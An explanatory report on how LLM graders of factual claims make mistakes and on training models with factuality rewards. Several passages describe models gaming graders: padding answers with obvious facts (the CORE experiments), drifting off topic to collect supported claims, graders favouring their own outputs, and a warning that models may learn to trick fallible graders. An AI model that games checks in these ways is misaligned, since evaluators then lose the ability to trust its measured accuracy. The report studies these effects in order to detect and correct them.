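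The study's test claims show that shared mistakes can be common. In the first round, the expert and the agent were both wrong on 11.2% of the test claims, and the experts corrected none of these because no disagreement prompted them to look again. A stronger agent can expose such a mistake later by disagreeing. This must have happened in some cases, since only 9.1% of the labels were still wrong after the third round, but mistakes that every agent shares with the expert would remain.

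The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements too. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a similar check. A grader had accepted 14,274 claims about European heart-disease guidelines, and experts reviewed 100 of them without seeing its verdicts. Five were wrong, including one that put a threshold at 175 heartbeats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second grader had disputed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%) of all the accepted claims were wrong, or about 450.

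In the same study, 27% of the disputed claims in the sample were wrong, compared with 2% of those chosen at random. A second grader is therefore useful for choosing which claims experts should check. The random claims are still necessary because there are far more of them, so even a 2% error rate adds up to many errors.

No perfect reference exists for testing a grader, so evaluators must choose one that suits the claims. A guideline or a stored answer works well when the question is what a particular text contains. Planted errors have a known answer, but they may be easier or harder to spot than the errors models make on their own. For open questions, the best labels probably come from experts who have seen several graders' arguments and can change their minds, with some agreements checked as well as the disagreements.

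### Correcting a measured error rate

A grader's mistakes distort comparisons between models, even when it makes the same kinds of mistake on both. If *e* is the true claim-level error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

measured error rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a grader detects 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. If 10% of an old model's claims are false and 2% of a new model's are, the grader would flag 10.7% of the old model's claims (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.03) and 4.5% of the new model's (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.03). The measured error rate would fall by a factor of only 2.4, although the true rate fell by a factor of five.

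Almost two thirds of the new model's measured errors are false alarms. As models improve, they make fewer false claims, so false alarms come to make up most of the measured errors even when the grader's false-alarm rate is low. In this example, a model that never makes a mistake would still have a measured error rate of 3%. If a grader is equally accurate on both models' true claims and equally accurate on their false ones, a published percentage reduction in errors will therefore tend to understate the real improvement.

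Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

*e* = (measured error rate − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

For the new model, this gives (4.54 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), which equals the true rate of 2%. The formula needs a set of claims that both people and the grader have labeled. The false claims in this set give the detection rate, and the true ones give the false-alarm rate. An agreement figure such as OpenAI's 75% is not enough, because many different pairs of rates can produce it.

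The labeled set also has to be large. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates. Suppose people label 200 false claims and 200 true ones, and the grader has checked enough of the new model's claims that the measured rate is nearly exact. The corrected error rate is then 2% plus or minus about 3 percentage points, a range that includes zero. With 5,000 true claims instead of 200, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points. The true claims matter most here because nearly all of the model's claims are true, so a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set first, then collecting more of whichever kind of claim contributes more uncertainty.

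Measuring how often a grader flags true and false claims once, then using those rates for every model, saves a lot of labeling but can distort comparisons between models, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Suppose two models both have a true error rate of 2%, but the grader wrongly flags 3% of the first model's true claims and 5% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes about more obscure facts. The grader then flags 4.5% of the first model's claims and 6.5% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the first model's rates gives 2% and 4.5%, so the second model wrongly appears to make more than twice as many errors.

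The difference *d* − *f*, known as Youden's J, indicates how much a correction can be trusted. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags carry no information. Since the formula divides by J, a low value magnifies any mistake in the rates. When Fiedler tested this on biology exam questions with Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one biology comparison, using the same rates for both models made the weaker model look better than the stronger one, and the confidence interval wrongly ruled out the correct ranking. Fiedler recommends labeling some answers from each model and comparing the J values before sharing any rates.

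The FActScore data show that a grader's bias can differ between real systems too. The ChatGPT grader overstated the share of supported facts by 6.8 percentage points for biographies written by ChatGPT but by only 0.8 points for those written by Perplexity AI. This nearly halved the measured gap between the two systems, from 13.2 points to 7.2.

Every version of the correction assumes that people's labels are correct, as Lee and colleagues state. If people miss errors that the grader catches, the formula makes the result less accurate. Suppose 10% of claims are false and a perfect grader flags exactly those, but the people who label the comparison set notice only 60% of them. They mark 6% of claims false, and the other 4% count as the grader's false alarms. The formula then lowers the error rate from the correct 10% to 6%.

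## Tests that look for graders' errors

Comparing a grader with human raters shows how often it errs but not why. To find the causes, researchers have written answers designed to fool graders, traced wrong verdicts to the step that produced them, and rechecked the labels in test sets. The cause matters most when comparing models, because a fault that affects some models more than others can rank a worse model above a better one. A fault that affects every model equally just raises or lowers all their scores.

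### Faults in splitting an answer into claims

A model can lower its claim-level error rate by padding its answers with claims that are almost certain to be true. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two models to do this. They wrote some biographies that gave only obvious facts and others that repeated safe facts in different words. They had Mistral 7B, an open model, write many more in both styles, then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the generated biographies.

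The table shows the share of claims that FActScore marked as supported. The last column shows the share with the researchers' remedy, a filter that ignores claims implied by generic statements such as "this person exists" and never counts both claims in a pair if one implies the other.

| | FActScore | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained on obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
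| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained on obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained to repeat itself | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's obvious facts scored 28 points higher than Mistral's normal biographies. SAFE, which searches the web, also gave the obvious facts a higher score (70.3%) than the biographies (61.7%). Combining precision and recall into one score wouldn't help, because an obvious claim counts toward both. OpenAI's grader lists a repeated claim only once, but its rules would probably still allow "Etelka Morvay was a person".

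The filter restores the right order here, but it also lowered the score of Mistral's normal answers on medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores with and without it are not comparable. Few real models are as extreme as these two, but models differ in how much they pad their answers.

An answer can also mislead even when every claim in it is true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built 1,303 test cases from books and television scripts that came with summaries. For each case, a program shuffled the events of the correct summary, and a language model wrote a new summary in which they happen in that order. In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so it seems to provoke the violence.

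The researchers measured how reliably a grader scores correct summaries above ones with reordered events, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore, running on GPT-4o mini, got 50.5, because every event it checked did happen. The same model got 64.2 when it read the whole summary at once, but only 58.6 when few events were out of order. DoveScore, the researchers' own grader, checks both the events and their order, and it beat earlier claim-by-claim graders by more than 8%. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, so a current one might do better on whole summaries. A better model would not fix this problem in FActScore, because its method discards the order of events before checking them.

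Splitting can also remove the context that a claim needs. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, gathered statements from 14 fact-checking test sets and had a language model judge, from each statement alone, whether anyone could check it. They discarded about 42% of the examples as ambiguous or uncheckable. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is. Missing context may reduce graders' accuracy less than the 42% suggests. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, cite an earlier finding that rewriting such statements to stand alone hardly improved graders' accuracy. But those graders had the source document, whereas a web grader must first work out what to search for.

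### Missing the evidence, or misreading it

A grader that finds no support for a claim may have failed to find the right page, or may have found it and misread it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these failures in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by checking 293 claims twice with an open 9-billion-parameter model. The model first searched small collections of passages chosen because they contained the evidence, then searched the full sources, which were about 20 million Wikipedia passages or an archive of web pages for each claim.

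In the small collections, one search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The grader still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that the evidence settled, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the model itself abstained, and in the other 18 the software's safety checks overturned the model's verdict. In one of those 18, the model reasoned correctly that a passage refuted a claim about Labor Day, but then entered "supported". A check detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

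With the full sources, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. More elaborate procedures, in which the model asked follow-up questions or chose its own searches, did not recover the loss. With the small collections, these procedures took two to nine times as many model calls and also gave no consistent gain. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of question answering in which accuracy rose up to about three searches and then leveled off. OpenAI's limit of three searches per claim therefore looks reasonable, though that study did not test fact-checking.

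A comparison of whole graders also suggests that more searching doesn't guarantee better verdicts. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several graders on answers whose claims people had labeled. The balanced score in the table, out of 100, weights supported and unsupported claims equally. The number of searches is an average over this test set and a second one.

| Grader | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced score |
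|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0 | 39% | 71 |
| SAFE, using GPT-4.1 | 107 | 34% | 62 |
| VeriScore, using GPT-4.1 | 19 | 50% | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 58% | 72 |
| EAVer | 3 | 64% | 74 |

SAFE made more than 100 searches per answer and did worse than the same model with no searches. Part of the gap may come from how SAFE splits answers, because the study scored only claims worded roughly like a labeled one. EAVer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for this task, groups related claims, searches only for groups where its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds. It still labeled more than a third of the unsupported claims as supported.

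EAVer was least accurate on claims in which it had medium confidence, judging 67% of them correctly, compared with 85% of high-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence ones. The researchers think this is because a claim about something obscure leads to a narrow search and a clear answer, while one about something familiar returns pages that are easy to misread. Their example is the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so relevant pages mention both years.

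### Wrong, copied and newer pages

A grader that reads a page correctly can still reach a wrong verdict if the page is wrong. According to *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), factuality graders typically treat all the pages they find as equally reliable. Models are also poor at spotting bad evidence when sources conflict. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models weighed claims from several sources. They relied far more on one source when it gave a sound method and statistics, and nearly as much when the statistics it gave were impossible.

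Graders can also mistake pages that copy one another for independent evidence. If three genealogy sites took the wrong birth year for Morvay, 1893, from the same family tree, a grader would find three pages giving 1893 and one obituary giving 1889. Repeating the search may not add independent evidence. In the *EAVer* comparison, 24% to 67% of the links that older graders collected for an answer were repeats.

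A grader will also mark a true claim false if the fact changes between the model's answer and the grader's search. Newer pages may include a fact-check of the claim being tested, which makes the grader's job too easy. *VeriTaS* (2026), a fact-checking test set, avoids both problems by allowing only pages published before the claim. A date limit is sensible for testing a grader, but whether it suits testing a chatbot depends on the purpose, because a limit set to the end of the model's training data would keep the grader from catching outdated answers that users receive.

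Cheng and colleagues found that scores on Google's test of answering with web search depend heavily on the search tool, so they give every tested model the same one. A grader's results depend on its search tool in the same way, which is a reason not to compare error rates from two companies whose graders search differently.

### Grading its own answers

A model that grades its own answers may be too generous. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with yes-or-no criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. They compared how often a model wrongly passed its own failing answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. Most of the 12 models favored their own answers on programming tasks. GPT-5 had the strongest bias and was 20 times as likely to pass its own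 faulty code as that of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On health answers, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, but it affected criteria about accuracy less than ones about communication. A few models graded their own answers more harshly than those of others.

Some of this apparent favoritism may be incompetence. A model's own wrong answers come from questions it finds hard, and it is likely to grade answers to those questions badly whoever wrote them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had noted that under some measures, a model's preference for its own answers counts as bias even when those answers are better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. About half of the earlier findings were then no longer statistically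 significant. On reading-comprehension questions, for instance, Llama 4 Scout had chosen its own wrong answer over a right one with a probability of 35%, only 6.5 percentage points more than for another model's wrong answer. Those tests asked the grader to choose between two answers. Pombal and colleagues, who used separate yes-or-no verdicts, report that some self-preference remained after they controlled for difficulty.

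In the GPT-5 evaluation, o3 graded its own answers as well as those of gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. If o3 was lenient toward its own answers, its measured error rate was too low and the real gap was larger. Self-preference, in the strict sense of a grader favoring its own answers, therefore can't explain GPT-5's advantage.

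Two other biases could run the opposite way. Models sometimes favor related models as well as themselves, and gpt-5-thinking is o3's successor. If OpenAI used a similar grader as a reward in training, gpt-5-thinking could also have learned to make errors that o3 tends to miss. The system card warns, in its section on deception, that models may learn to trick fallible graders. Only a strong bias of this kind would produce a fivefold gap, but OpenAI could easily have checked for one with a second grader from another company.

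The risk is smaller when the grader only compares an answer with a stored one. A Gemini model grades Google's search test, and another Gemini model has the top score, but the grader is given the correct answer, which leaves less room for leniency.

### Unstable verdicts and low precision

The same grader can give different verdicts on the same claim. Pavlíček and colleagues sometimes got different results from identical requests, possibly because of how the server stored earlier requests. When a single copy of the model handled all requests, the verdicts varied less, and one search procedure gained one to four points. A study that reports a gain of that size from a new method needs repeated runs to show that the method caused it.

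OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that scores from its disallowed-content tests are not directly comparable with scores published elsewhere, because graders and datasets change over time. The same caution applies to hallucination rates from different years.

In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges a weakness in its grader of factual claims. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then used a grader to estimate how often it would misbehave. OpenAI did not consider the estimated increases especially risky, partly because fabricated facts were very rare overall and partly because the grader for them is "known to have lower precision". This means a relatively large share of its flags are false alarms, as is usual when errors are rare. A reader who discounts an increase for this reason should also discount a decrease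 from the same grader. The simulation added more uncertainty, because its estimated rates for the behaviors OpenAI tracked were typically off by a factor of 1.5 when checked against real use of the previous model.

### Mistakes in the test sets

Researchers choose graders by testing them on labeled claims, but some of the labels are wrong. After removing uncheckable statements, Seo and colleagues had 1,749 examples. Four language models checked each one against its document, and three automated reviewers assessed their reasoning. This left 344 examples in which a model disagreed with the label and gave a seemingly good reason. When the researchers examined these by hand, they found that the label was wrong in 117, the example was ambiguous in 159, and the models were clearly mistaken in the other 68.

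In one ambiguous example, the document used the name "United" and the statement used "Red Devils," a nickname of Manchester United. The answer depends on how much outside knowledge the grader may use to decide whether the names mean the same team.

Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous examples changed the ranking of graders. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth out of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The wrong and ambiguous examples made up 16% of the set, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original test sets, because they had filtered and sampled those sets. They inspected only examples that at least one of four models had disputed. Two of those models came from OpenAI, so this selection could have favored o1 if related models tend to dispute the same labels.

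### Which faults can reverse a ranking

Two graders can be equally accurate and still be biased in opposite directions. Godbole and Jia compared five graders that check claims against a supplied document. On one set of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while a version of MiniCheck with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2. When Godbole and Jia counted whole summaries instead of single claims, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

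The bias could also depend on which model wrote the answers, as in Fiedler's tests. On a set of news articles, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models but only 0.8 for large ones. The graders also relied on how much wording a claim shared with the document. On summaries and long answers, they missed about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the document, and tended to reject supported claims that used different words. A model that copies its source will therefore look more accurate than an equally accurate one that paraphrases.

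GPT-4 Turbo got the comparison wrong for 26% of pairs of systems. This includes every pair where only the grader or only people found a significant difference, so the errors are less serious than they sound. None of the five graders found a system significantly better when people had found it significantly worse. At least with these graders, large differences are therefore fairly reliable, but small ones are not.

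How a grader treats undecided claims can also change a score a lot. *FactReasoner* (2025) compares several graders on the same answers, running each with the same small model, Granite 8B. One based on FActScore, which must give a verdict on every claim, marked 72% of the claims as supported. Another left more than half of the claims undecided and marked only 38% as supported. If one model makes more hard-to-check claims than another, the choice between two such graders could determine which model looks more accurate.

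On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, longer answers can score higher because they have more chances to meet the test's criteria. GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but after OpenAI deducted about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, GPT-5.1 had 50.9 and GPT-5 had 57.7.

The table sorts the main faults by what they do when they affect all models equally and when they could reverse a ranking.

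| Fault | Effect on all models | Could reverse a ranking if |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting unsupported claims | Error rates too low | One model's errors are harder to spot |
| Counting obvious claims | Error rates too low | One model pads its answers more |
| Ignoring how claims connect | Error rates too low | One model more often confuses order or cause |
| Failing to find evidence | Error rates too high, if unsure claims count as errors | One model states more obscure facts |
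| Using pages newer than the answer | Error rates too high | The models' training data end at different dates |
| Self-preference | None, if the grader is unrelated to the models | The grader is one of the models or a relative |
| Variation between runs | Mostly averages out | The models' scores are close |

### What the remedies achieved

Using several graders helps somewhat. Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five models from different companies and found it at least as accurate as each member. The vote also showed less self-preference, though some remained. The quality of the members mattered more than their variety. A vote can't correct an error that most members share, such as trusting the same wrong page.

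Allowing an "unsure" verdict should stop graders from guessing, but it has a weaker record because graders use it badly. On the real-world claims that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, checks that changed doubtful verdicts to "not enough information" lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65%. They also report that no system in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 at recognizing claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Scoring rules may also discourage the verdict. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) uses an accuracy measure that counts "uncertain" as wrong, which gives graders the same incentive to guess that ordinary tests give chatbots.

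Better instructions and training have had clearer benefits. Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, which improved nearly every model they tested and raised o1's balanced score from 85.4 to 88.7. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter grader on claims that require several steps of reasoning, which raised its overall score from 81.1 to 83.8 and its score on one especially complex test set from 58.5 to 66.0. One version of EAVer accepted 38.5% of unsupported claims at first, and 34.2% after a second round of training that corrected only its verdicts.

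Researchers can also use human audits to adjust a grader. Many graders give each claim a score and accept the claim if the score is above a cutoff, usually 0.5. Godbole and Jia found that choosing the cutoff on a sample of human-labeled claims consistently brought the estimated error rate closer to the true one. For graders without a cutoff, correcting the estimated error rate afterwards could also help, with some caveats. Godbole and Jia advise checking a grader's bias by hand on every new subject and system, because it varied so much between datasets.

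## Training trials for answers from memory

A grader that checks facts can be used to train a model as well as to test it. The model then learns to do whatever raises its score, which may include telling the truth, saying less, or exploiting the grader's mistakes. Most published trials used small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The trained models answer without web access, although the grader often uses web pages during training.

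### Early trials with preference pairs

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had an early Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. They scored every biography with FActScore, paired up biographies of the same person, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. A Llama 2 model trained only to imitate the biographies wrote 12.2 correct facts and 5.2 incorrect ones per new person. With preference training, it wrote 17.1 correct facts and 2.0 incorrect ones.

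FActScore was used both to train the models and to test them, so the researchers also hired people to check the answers of a Llama 1 model. These raters judged 58% of the facts in its biographies correct without preference training and 85% with it. FActScore's figures, 67% and 92%, were both too high, but they showed nearly the same gain (25 percentage points, compared with 27). On medical questions, the gain was 27 points according to FActScore and 18 according to the raters.

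A second version used no outside source. It turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times, and scored the claim by how often the model gave its most common answer. This cut errors almost as much, to 2.1 per biography, but the number of correct facts also fell slightly, to 11.3.

Training a model to prefer biographies that are better than it can write from memory can make its answers from memory less accurate. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B, whose biographies had a FActScore of 39.1 when written from memory and 55.4 when written with retrieved documents. Training the model to prefer the biographies written with documents lowered its score without documents to 23.5. Training it instead on pairs of biographies it had written from memory, ranked by FActScore, raised the score to 41.6. The biographies written with documents probably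 contained facts the model didn't know, so the drop fits the fine-tuning experiments of Gekhman and colleagues.

### How a group of answers becomes a training signal

Preference training usually relies on pairs collected once, before training starts. Most newer trials use online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers as it changes. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), works as follows:

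1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often between four and eight.
2. A grader scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores.
4. Training makes the answers that scored above average more likely and those below average less likely.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities, which helps the model keep its other skills.

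Suppose a model answers a question four times. One answer is right, one is "I don't know" and two are wrong. The table compares a right-or-wrong reward with a three-way reward, which also distinguishes wrong answers from abstentions.

| Answer | Right-or-wrong score | Difference from average | Three-way score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
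| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages the abstention as much as the two wrong answers, while the three-way reward makes the abstention slightly more likely. If the first answer had also been wrong, all four answers would score zero under the right-or-wrong reward, and the model would learn nothing from the question. The three-way reward would strongly favor abstaining in that case.

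With three-way scores, the group's average is the number of right answers minus wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. An abstention therefore scores above the average exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. The reward trains the model to abstain when an attempted answer is less than 50% likely to be right, the same threshold as in a test with a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers.

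### Three-way rewards in practice

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions with stored answers, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives Llama's average results without retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

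| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Fine-tuned on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned with some "I don't know" answers | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers but eliminated abstention, as expected from the scoring argument. Compared with the untrained model, the three-way reward produced about one fewer right answer and 33 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Both drops were larger for Qwen, whose right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% and wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%.

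The third row comes from a method called R-Tuning. The researchers asked the model each training question 256 times, changed the target answer to "I don't know" if every attempt failed, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The trained model declined nearly as often as the model with the three-way reward, but its remaining answers were no more accurate than before training, so it had not learned which questions to decline. On school mathematics, it declined 91% of the problems and got 2% right. The model with the three-way reward got 85% right, slightly more than before training.

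Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three scores for abstaining on CRAG, this time giving the model retrieved documents. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 per 100 questions and right answers by 1.1. Raising it to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 and right answers by another 6.1. The second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does considerably more harm than a right one does good.

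The grader mattered even more than the score for abstaining. When the researchers replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model declined to answer about 96% of questions and got almost none right. This was probably because the rule rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, so the model lost points whenever it tried to answer. An overly strict grader can therefore make a model abstain too often even when the reward is well designed.

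### Long answers and the temptation to wander off topic

In a long answer, a model can also raise its score by changing what it writes about. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, gives an example from early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and offered to discuss immigration law. It then stated many correct facts about immigration law, so the answer was accurate and detailed but contained little about him.

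Their reward has three parts:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

*T* is the total number of claims checked, and *F* is the number of those claims that web search results support. The first part measures precision, the second measures detail, and the third measures relevance and general quality. Adding 1 to *T* avoids division by zero and also discourages very short answers, because an answer with one supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while an answer with nine out of nine scores 0.9.

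The claims came from VeriScore, which originally took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training. The researchers ran its steps in parallel on 32 powerful graphics processors and cut the time to under five seconds. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, then trained it with this reward on about 4,000 questions written by another model. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. A win rate of 50% means a GPT-4o judge found the answers as helpful as the original model's.

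| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

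The second reward produced answers with the highest precision and many more supported claims than the original model's, but the judge preferred them only 37% of the time. When the researchers read the answers, they found more general statements that were true but less relevant. Adding the relevance term restored helpfulness and reduced precision only slightly. The researchers chose the version without the detail term as their main model.

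Preference training on the same kind of data reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The main advantage of online training in this study was therefore better answers rather than fewer errors. The study didn't have people check its results, and a version of VeriScore supplied both the reward and the test. The reward and the test used different underlying models, which reduces the risk that the trained model learned one grader's quirks but doesn't rule it out.

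### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach, with a reward of 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the evidence and 0 otherwise. A 32-billion-parameter model checks the whole answer against passages from web pages saved in advance, without splitting the answer into claims. This method checked two to four times as many answers in the same time as a VeriScore reward. A claim that the passages neither support nor contradict does not lower the reward.

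The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on questions that people had asked chatbots. The table gives results for the larger model. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over a reference model's on general requests.

| Qwen3 8B | Claims wrong in long answers | Short questions wrong | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
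| Preference training | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The reward for general quality came from a model that rated whole answers from 0 to 10. Training with this reward made long answers less accurate. Correcting a factual error in one example answer raised its rating by only 0.1, so the rating model evidently gave facts little weight.

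The all-or-nothing reward mostly removed false claims. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The average score over ten tests of other skills rose slightly, from 61.6 to 62.2. The researchers had a rule to stop training if the score on any of these tests fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why other skills survived.

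The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adds a theoretical reason. If *β* is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the best possible model under this kind of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × *e*^(reward/*β*)

Every error-free answer gets the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves their relative proportions unchanged. Only answers with errors become rarer. A reward based on the share of correct claims would also change the relative proportions of answers with errors.

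This property doesn't prevent answers from getting shorter. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to some question are long and error-free, 4% are short and error-free, and the other 95% contain an error. If training removes all the answers with errors and keeps the rest in the same proportions, 20% of the answers will be long and 80% short. The effect is strongest on hard questions, where long answers almost always contain an error.

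Chen, Asai and colleagues found that when the penalty for departing from the model's original behavior was too weak, answers became very short and uninformative. Tripling the penalty restored most of the detail. The penalty matters even more on short questions, where "I don't know" earns the same reward of 1 as a right answer. Only the penalty keeps the model from declining every question, which would earn the maximum reward.

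It is less clear that scoring whole answers as 1 or 0 is better than scoring the share of correct claims. The VeriScore reward in this comparison measured only that share, without the relevance term that had restored helpfulness in the Meta study. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found little difference between an all-or-nothing score and the share of supported claims, though the share gave slightly better accuracy per claim.

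### The price in missing information

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, a model from Xiaomi, on a mix of questions that called for short and long answers. For short answers, the model earned 1 for being right, 0.1 for declining to answer and 0 for being wrong. A long answer earned 1 only if the reference documents supported every claim, minus up to 0.2 for too little information and 0.2 for formatting faults such as repetition. Unlike the previous study, this one did not penalize moving away from the original model.

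Both models made fewer errors and wrote much less. For Qwen, multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct shows what readers gained and lost. These figures are for the version that also had to summarize its reasoning for the grader.

| Qwen3-4B | Claims per answer | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before training | 16.6 | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Biographies, after training | 8.0 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
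| LongFact, before training | 22.6 | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact, after training | 14.7 | 14.3 | 0.4 |

The biographies improved in every respect, even though the model now declined to write roughly 30% of them. On LongFact, the share of correct claims rose from 90% to 97%. Each answer contained two fewer false claims but also six fewer true ones, so whether the answers were better overall depends on the reader.

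The researchers tried two other ways to keep answers informative. The first gave a bonus when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. This hardly changed the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the new, shorter ones. The second rewarded the number of claims directly. Answers grew longer, but this version was the least accurate of those tested.

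Effects on other skills varied. MiMo's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 49% to 65%. Qwen's score stayed at 63% in the version with summarized reasoning but fell to 55% in a version where the grader saw only final answers. The researchers suspect that their training data were worse than Qwen's original training data.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues addressed missing information with checklists of what each answer should contain. They compared five rewards on Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 4,000 prompts, half of them with a document. The table shows Qwen's LongFact results, averaged over two graders, and its win rate against a fixed model in creative writing, which none of the rewards was meant to improve.

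| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Answers with every claim supported | Checklist covered | Claims per answer | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17% | 25% | 23 | 21% |
| Support only | 33% | 27% | 20 | 11% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 25% | 30% | 28 | 21% |
| Support and checklist | 19% | 32% | 31 | 18% |
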